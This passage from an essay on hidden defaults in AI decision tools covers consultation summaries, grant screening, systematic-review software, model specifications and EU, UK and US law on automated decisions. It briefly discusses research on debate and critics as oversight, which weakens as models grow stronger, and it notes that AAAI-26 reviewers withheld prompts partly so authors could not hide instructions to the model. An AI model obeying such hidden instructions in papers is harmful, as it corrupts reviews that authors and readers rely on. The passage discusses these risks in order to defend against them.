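Even an imperfect critic could save a reviewer a lot of time. In the earlier example, where one summary in 25 omitted something decisive, an official needed more than eight hours of checking to find each omission. Suppose a critic flags three of the four faulty summaries in a batch of 100 and wrongly flags 20 others. Checking only those 23, at 20 minutes each, takes less than eight hours and finds three omissions, which is about two and a half hours per omission. But the official misses the fourth omission and has less reason than before to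 look for it.

These rates are invented, and research on how well critics keep up with the models they check is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found larger models to be better critics but also to write answers that are harder to criticise. Other researchers compared four oversight games and found that debate gave the weaker side its best chance of success at a given gap in ability. In all four games, that chance fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

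A 400-word page leaves out nearly everything in 3,300 comments, so a full list of omissions would be much longer than the page. The critic has to rank the omissions, and ranking them by number of comments would put disabled access near the bottom again. The critic may also make the same mistakes as the summariser. If the same model does both jobs, it will probably treat the shopkeepers' comments about lost trade as comments about parking, and report that the page covers them. Asking the traders' association to write the critic's instructions would be an easy way to get a different list.

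### Summaries built in stages

Another remedy for long records is to summarise them in stages and keep each stage. OpenAI tried this on books in 2021, using a model that summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. A reader who doubts a sentence can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage. The asylum summaries in the Home Office pilot did not allow this.

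Splitting work into stages creates new choices. Suppose the bus-lane tool splits its 3,300 comments into 33 batches of 100 and drops any topic with fewer than five mentions in a batch. If the 140 comments on disabled access are spread as evenly as possible, 25 batches contain four each and lose the topic, while eight contain five each and keep it. The next stage counts 40 comments instead of 140, or 1.2% instead of 4.2%, so even a final cut-off of 2% would remove the topic. If the tool sorted comments by neighbourhood instead, and 100 of the 140 came from streets around a hospital, the topic would probably survive. Batching has no obvious connection with disabled people, so people are unlikely to ask about it.

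Tracing doesn't help when a topic disappears, because there is no sentence to trace. Each stage would have to list what it dropped, with counts, so that the final stage could total them. The notes also have to contain the right information. When Liu and Liu had a model take notes on company filings section by section, the risk disclosure lost all its influence.

Checking each stage is an established idea in alignment research. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of failure modes and remedies, describes training in which an evaluator scores a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. The evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has an answer that someone can verify. Some steps in a summary also have verifiable answers, such as whether a comment mentions a crossing, but whether "parking" and "local trade" are one topic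 or two is a matter of judgment.

### Asking before settling an ambiguity

A model that notices an ambiguous instruction could ask about it before doing any work. ChatGPT could have asked Fox whether "DEI" meant hiring and training programmes or any work about a minority. According to the subtitle of *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

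Whether an AI tool asks for clarification depends on more than its model. *AM-Bench* (2026) took 48 computing tasks with complete instructions and wrote six variants of each, in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and passes messages between it and the user. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. How often the systems asked for clarification, and how much they could gain from the answers, varied more between harnesses than between models. A council that wants a tool to ask questions should therefore look at the vendor's software as well as the model.

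The tasks in that test came from benchmarks for software agents. An agent that can't identify which file to edit may fail visibly, but a model that can't determine what "DEI" means can still fill in a thousand rows of a spreadsheet and produce a result that looks finished.

A clarifying question reaches only the person using the tool. Fox would probably have answered that he wanted any connection at all to count, since he defended some of the broadest labels under oath. His answer might not have saved any grants, but it would have put a definition in writing. If the tool had printed that definition above the column of rationales, McDonald would have known what "Yes" meant. The tool should therefore show the answer to a clarifying question on whatever the reviewer reads.

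### Showing more than one answer

Sometimes the tool can work through several readings and report them all instead of asking. The bus-lane page could print all three headlines about support for the scheme, each with its method of counting. That takes three lines and shows the councillor that the result depends on how the tool counts. Fox's spreadsheet could likewise have had one column for each definition of DEI.

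The number of versions grows fast, and the hardship tool already had eight for every applicant. Few officers would read eight summaries, so the tool could compare them first and show only one unless they seem to support different decisions. Someone should still check a sample of the cases where it shows only one.

Somebody must also decide which readings are reasonable enough to show. Equal space for two sides can mislead when the law or the evidence has settled the matter, as with the retrieval quotas that gave each side two places. An official who sees three accurate headlines can also announce whichever suits the scheme, which previously required rerunning the tool. Printing all three on the page that goes to the public makes this harder than showing them only on the official's screen.

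### Approving the rules before the tool applies them

Debaters, critics and plural answers all give a person more to read at the end. ReviewPilot, a research tool released in October 2026, moves human approval earlier. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built it for systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study on a topic, exclude those that don't meet set criteria, and extract the same facts from the rest.

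The researcher first states and confirms which studies qualify. A model then drafts more detailed guidance from those criteria and up to 200 of the papers found. The guidance defines terms, lists kinds of study to include and exclude, and sets rules for breaking ties. The researcher can edit it and must confirm it before screening begins. After screening, the same happens with the list of facts to extract, and then with the rules for recording borderline cases. If the researcher later changes a confirmed rule, the software marks every result that depended on it as out of date until someone reruns that stage.

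Several of ReviewPilot's defaults lean towards keeping papers. The model gives each paper one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and the tool drops only papers given either "exclude" label. It keeps uncertain papers and those for which the model fails to give an answer. The contract tool at Veterans Affairs, by contrast, treated a blank record as grounds for cutting a contract. ReviewPilot also records a reason for each exclusion. In a trial review of research on human–computer interaction, a researcher read some of these reasons and reinstated three papers.

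One default instead favors exclusion. The model is supposed to quote the words that justify excluding a paper. If the software can't find the quotation in the paper's title or abstract, it flags the paper for human review but leaves it excluded in the meantime.

Xue and colleagues tested the screening on 5,614 papers about four diseases, of which experts had included 854. They compared ReviewPilot with AgentSLR, an existing tool, using three models. ReviewPilot had the higher score each time on a version of F1 that averages the results for included and excluded papers. The published figures also make it possible to work out how many relevant papers each tool missed:

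| Model | Papers kept by ReviewPilot | Relevant papers it missed | Papers kept by AgentSLR | Relevant papers it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 27% | about 97 | 33% | about 89 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 26% | about 109 | 33% | about 74 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29% | about 77 | 42% | about 34 |

ReviewPilot missed more relevant papers with every model, but it scored higher because it let through far fewer irrelevant ones. That trade-off may suit a team with little time but not a review of a dangerous disease, where a missed study could matter more than a week of extra reading. Like a hiring firm's cut-off, the score reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse.

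The scores also don't show what the confirmations contribute. The test used criteria from a published template, and the developers had refined the tool using results on the same papers. They leave the effect on the quality of people's decisions to future work.

When people approve a rule in advance, they can't yet see what it will do. An officer who confirms a 5% cut-off before the bus-lane tool runs doesn't know that it will remove the topic of disabled access. A trial run on a few hundred comments, with a list of the topics kept and removed, would make the officer's decision better informed. People can also confirm a draft rule without much thought, just as reviewers accept a tool's suggestions at the end.

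It also matters who confirms the choices. In a systematic review, the researchers who approve the criteria will usually rely on the results themselves. At the council, the officer would approve the prompt, but the councillor would rely on the results. If she received the prompt and the cut-off a week earlier, she could review them in a few minutes, and she is the person most likely to ask why the question covers only design.

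### Defaults that come with the model

The company that trained the model settles some choices before they reach the council. Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets defaults and states who may change them.

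OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes rules that nobody can override from defaults that users or developers can. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it has had five levels of authority since September 2025: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules hold in every conversation, and guidelines are the weakest defaults. A "developer" is a business that builds a product on the model, and a "user" is whoever types into it.

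For contested topics, a rule's level of authority matters as much as its wording. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in an earlier version of the spec. Two of them told the model to "assume an objective point of view" and to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both were user-level rules, which made them defaults. A vendor could switch off the objective point of view for a good reason, such as building a tool for practising debates, or to make council summaries sound favourable.

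In the bus-lane case, the vendor is the developer and the officer is the user. The councillor and the residents have no place in the order of authority, because they never type anything into the tool. The councillor could read the whole Model Spec and still not know whether the vendor or the officer had changed a default before the page reached her.

Revisions to the document can help with some badly worded prompts. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could change the response if an officer asked why residents support a scheme that most of them oppose. It would not affect the prompt "Summarise residents' main concerns about the design of the bus lane", because that contains no false premise.

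Models also may not always follow a published default. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that its models followed an earlier version of the spec much better than before but still had "significant room for growth". Settings outside the document can change as well. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on two ChatGPT settings because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened the "extended" setting too, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

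OpenAI made several changes to its Model Spec in September 2025 after gathering public input through a process it calls Collective Alignment. Public comment works better for general rules, such as how to discuss politics, than for a 5% cut-off in one council's software, which the Model Spec was never meant to cover.

### Objections to flagging every choice

Every tool needs some default, so no tool can be neutral. Someone who asks an assistant for a quick dinner recipe will get salmon or lentils, and asking about diet first is also a default. Some defaults are still better than others, and organisations can compare them by what happens when they are wrong. If ReviewPilot wrongly keeps an uncertain paper, someone wastes a few minutes reading it, but a firm whose hiring filter wrongly rejects an uncertain applicant never finds out about the mistake.

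Constant questions would also exhaust people, who would then click through them without thinking. In the experiment on checking emissions figures, even a small amount of extra work led participants to make fewer corrections. But most upstream choices apply to many cases, so there is seldom a need to ask about each one. Asking officers about the hardship tool's three settings for all 200 applications would mean 600 questions. Asking once, when the council set up the tool, would mean three, or just one if the question covered only the definition, which changed the most decisions in the test.

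A definition written for typical applicants may not fit someone who has savings but can't access them, just as the broader definition of DEI didn't settle the grant about the Uyghurs. If the tool can detect that a case doesn't fit the definition, it could ask again. Each organisation would have to find out how many questions its staff will answer carefully before they stop reading them.

The hardest objection to answer is that somebody has to decide which choices to flag. A vendor could ask the council to approve the date format and the font while leaving the 5% cut-off in a menu. Flagging would then make matters worse, because the officer would believe she had approved everything important.

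The council can limit this by separating the full list from the short one. The vendor would publish every setting, and the tool would flag only those that meet a rule the council had fixed beforehand, such as changing more than 5% of decisions in a test. Few councillors would read the full list, but an opponent of the scheme might, and could ask for a setting to be added to the short one. Someone has to choose the cut-off in that rule too, but people outside the council could see this one and argue about it.

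Even a full list of settings omits choices that nobody knew they were making, such as leaving "local trade" off the list of topics. The shopkeepers could discover this only by reading the topics before the tool sorted the comments, or by reading the page afterwards.

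## Who may set a default, and what the law requires

The shopkeepers could ask a court to review the council's vote on the bus lane, but they would find it harder to challenge the list of topics, the officer's prompt or the vendor's 5% cut-off. Many legal duties apply only to "the decision", which the council made when it voted. The vendor can say it decided nothing, and the councillor can truthfully say she considered everything on the page.

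### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells scores estimating how likely people are to meet future payments. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to enter contracts.

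Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that "decision" includes the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, did automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself the automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit.

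The judges reasoned that without this reading, nobody would have to give OQ an explanation. SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, a decisive score is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

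Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use scores. The CJEU gave no percentage for a "determining role", and the refusal rate for low scorers can mislead on its own. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it refuses only 10 of 100 otherwise similar applicants with high scores, the score decides most cases. If it refuses 93 of them, perhaps because of a strict income test, the score makes very little difference. A court needs both rates to distinguish these situations, and a rejected applicant usually doesn't have either.

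German courts disagreed about who had to prove the score's influence. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumed that a firm that pays for a score is strongly influenced by it, unless evidence shows otherwise. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the Bayreuth court awarded the claimant €3,000, while higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined the individual refusal.

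According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on 21 October 2026 that people can demand a fuller account of how SCHUFA calculated their score only once the score has had a concrete consequence for them. Hubrig also explains that if a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA sends a score, courts should now presume that the score caused it. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the court overturned rulings from Dresden that had gone further, and that four cases must be reheard there.

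Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that the court has turned a right to information into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The objection is strong for upstream choices, because nobody can challenge a weighting until it has led to someone being refused a loan or a flat. The presumption still helps a good deal, since applicants no longer have to prove what happened inside the bank, which almost none of them could do.

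An Austrian case shows how the ruling can affect the firm that produces a score differently from the firm that uses it. An energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the data protection authority found in September 2025 that no person had been involved. The authority accepted that the supplier's automatic check was necessary for entering into a contract. The credit agency KSV1870, which had supplied the score, had no contract with the customer and no other exception to rely on, so the authority barred it from scoring the customer for automated decisions without consent. It also found that both companies had given the customer too little information.

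Even a good explanation may not address the contested choice. In a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a system used their data, which need not include the algorithm itself. It suggested telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the notation used for the bus lane, this changes the record, *x*, and keeps the tool, *T*. An applicant may learn that closing one credit card would have raised her score, but she won't learn whether another defensible weighting would have got her the loan.

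The SCHUFA ruling also covers only decisions about individuals. It could plausibly apply to a rating like Workday's if employers in the EU rejected nearly everyone rated "low", but it wouldn't help residents if a consultation summary left out their objections.

Legislators can settle some upstream choices directly. Germany's earlier law allowed scores to use someone's address if other data was also used and the person had been told. A new scoring rule, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The February draft banned address data altogether, and Bitkom (2026), an industry association, objected to the lack of exceptions. People can reasonably disagree about such a ban, since an address may help predict repayment but may also stand in for income or ethnic origin. In this case, they debated it publicly before the rule applied to anyone.

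### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

The article doesn't mention prompts, source lists or cut-offs. A lawyer could argue that it covers them indirectly, because nobody can correctly interpret a page listing "residents' main concerns" without knowing that the tool dropped every topic below 5%. On a narrower reading, the provider complies by explaining the system in general terms and adding a button to reject the output, although that button would not show a recruiter the applicants a filter had removed.

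Two other parts of the Act bear more directly on the contested choices. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. An officer who uploads web forms but leaves out emails would have trouble meeting that standard. The provider's technical documentation must also describe the main design choices, including what the system optimises for. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the person reviewing an output has no general right to see it.

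These rules do not cover every tool that shapes a decision. The high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits and asylum, and probably excludes a council's consultation tool. Article 6 also exempts some systems in listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a "preparatory task". A provider could try to claim this exemption for a summarising tool, but systems that profile people do not qualify. The CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's score as merely preparatory because banks relied on it so heavily, and regulators may need similar reasoning when providers claim the exemption.

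An amending regulation has also delayed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The National Law Review reported that it moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. A rejected applicant therefore can't yet rely on Article 14 in December 2026.

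### Transparency records in Britain

Britain has no general AI statute. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools in a standard format. The asylum tools had no record when lawyers reviewed them in March 2026. On 8 July 2026, however, the schools inspectorate Ofsted published a record for its *Survey Summarisation Tool*, which condenses comments from parents and learners for inspectors.

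The record names the National Director for Education as the senior responsible owner and GPT-5 mini as the model. It lists omission as a risk, since inspectors may give a matter less weight because they "trust the AI's judgement of what is most important". In early tests, the themes did not always reflect the diversity of responses, so Ofsted changed the prompts. During the pilot, inspectors still read every comment.

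But the record only describes the prompts. It shows that some functions will switch off when a survey has too few responses, but doesn't give the minimum. Without that number, a parent couldn't argue that the cut-off is too high.

In its 2025 AI Playbook, the government asks departments for "meaningful human control at the right stage". Officials who control only the final decision may step in after that stage has passed. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group think courts can use the Playbook to help interpret existing law. They also rely on the Tameside duty, named after a 1970s case, which requires officials to make reasonable enquiries before they decide. They think the Home Office risks breaching this duty unless it properly checks how the asylum tools affect the quality of decisions and whether a safer alternative would work. No court has ruled on that argument. If one accepted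 it, failing to test a default could become a legal problem even where nobody can prove that the default changed a particular case.

### US rules on buying AI

In the US, two April 2025 memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cover how federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). M-25-21 sets extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This definition resembles the CJEU's "determining role" and raises the same difficulty, because an agency can argue that the safeguards don't apply if its staff merely consult the tool.

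In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Under December 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (M-26-04), agencies had to write both principles into their contracts and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

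The exception for visible judgments is useful because the order lets vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, so an agency could learn about defaults that would otherwise stay hidden. But "ideological neutrality" is a contested term. The order gives DEI as an example of dogma, and someone who regards attention to excluded groups as part of accuracy will see that as taking a side. The order's defenders can reply that an elected government may decide what kind of product it buys.

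The order also does not regulate the user's own prompt. Even with a model that met every requirement, Fox could have asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, and the order would have treated the model's judgment as prompted by the user.

Anyone who relies on these documents should first check for a later version. None of them is a statute, and M-25-22 replaced a purchasing memo that the Biden administration issued about six months earlier.

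### Whether writing software amounts to making policy

When a US agency wants to adopt a binding rule, it must normally publish a draft and consider public comments. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that agencies can bypass this procedure when programmers turn policy into code. Her main example was Colorado's public benefits system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into it, including one that denied Medicaid to some women with breast cancer because of income limits that were not in the law. Caseworkers then applied the rules as if legislators or regulators had adopted them.

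Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger extended the argument to machine learning in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). One of their examples is software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They argue that officials treat such software as an ordinary purchase and let the vendor decide what the software predicts and which errors to tolerate. They want agencies to deliberate about those choices and to buy systems that users can question.

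One reply is that Colorado's worst errors were already illegal, and anyone could find them by comparing the code with the statute. Citron's argument matters more where the law leaves room for choice, as it does between two definitions of hardship. A programmer has even more influence there because neither definition contradicts the statute.

*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, argues that machine learning can fit within existing administrative law, partly because someone has to specify its objective mathematically before it can run. The argument works well for a system that predicts a defined outcome, but less well for a language model, which will process a thousand grants under a term that nobody has defined.

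Requiring public comment could also delay a ten-minute correction to a prompt by months. US law already exempts interpretive rules, internal procedures, and matters relating to grants, benefits and contracts from this requirement. The exemption for grants alone would probably have covered the humanities prompt. Citron's idea would be more workable if agencies asked for comments only on the few defaults that change many decisions and let staff adjust the rest.

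### Matching the remedy to the choice

The hardship-grant test suggests how a council might divide this authority. Councillors should adopt the definition of hardship in public, because that default changed the most decisions. A named officer could choose the source list and explain the choice in writing, and the vendor could set the length of the summary. Each default must be lawful, even if it changes few decisions.

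The council would then need ways for other people to find out about these choices and object to them.

| Remedy | What it makes possible | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing prompts | Residents see that the question covers only the lane's design | Cut-offs and source lists set elsewhere in the software |
| Logging changes | An auditor sees that each revision made a filter stricter | Defaults that nobody ever changed |
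| Naming an owner for each default | Someone has to justify the 5% cut-off | An owner who benefits from the result |
| Notifying affected people | A claimant knows to ask about an AI summary | Errors that only the text would reveal |
| Letting people see and correct a summary | A claimant can restore an omitted threat | People filtered out before anyone writes a summary |

A log needs to begin with a complete list of settings, or it will record only changes to the vendor's choices. Ownership works best when each setting has its own named owner. Ofsted's record lists one director as the owner of the whole tool, and that director may never have seen the threshold that switches functions off.

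For asylum claims, a right to correct the summary would probably help claimants more than publication of the prompt. The teacher in the earlier example knows that police threatened her, and would immediately notice that the summary left this out. If an official needed ten minutes to check her corrections against the transcript, the time saved in the pilot would fall from 23 minutes to 13. The process would also require translation and, for many claimants, legal help. Some claimants might use it to add new claims, which the official would have to assess separately.

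### The case for withholding prompts

The strongest practical argument against publishing an AI tool's prompt is that people will tailor their writing to it. A large AI conference, AAAI-26, gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) withheld the exact prompts to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to them or hide instructions to the model in the text. The researchers may reuse the system, so releasing the prompts after the conference would not have removed the risk.

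They did publish a short description of each prompt, and these descriptions reveal a default that researchers can debate without seeing its exact wording. When judging a paper's significance, the model had to disregard preprints, which researchers post before peer review. This rule keeps unreviewed work out of the comparison, but it could also make a paper look original when someone else had already posted the same idea.

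The organisers also saved the output of every stage, so people can see when the system found a flaw but left it out of the final review. In a test on papers with deliberately inserted flaws, the stage that checked significance caught 82 of 154 significance flaws, but the final reviews mentioned only 69. The complete system still did much better than a single prompt, which caught 40.

The harm from gaming depends on what people learn. If a council publishes its definition of hardship, applicants can send the right evidence, which the council should want. If it publishes the phrases that make a model answer "yes", applicants can copy them whether or not they are in need. A campaign that knew about the 5% cut-off could organise just enough letters to pass it, though residents with a genuine shared concern could do the same.

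A council could therefore publish its definitions, sources and cut-offs, and give the exact prompts to an independent auditor. The auditor would need to compare the public description with the prompts. For example, "The prompt asks whether each grant relates to DEI" would have accurately described Fox's prompt but left out the words "at all".
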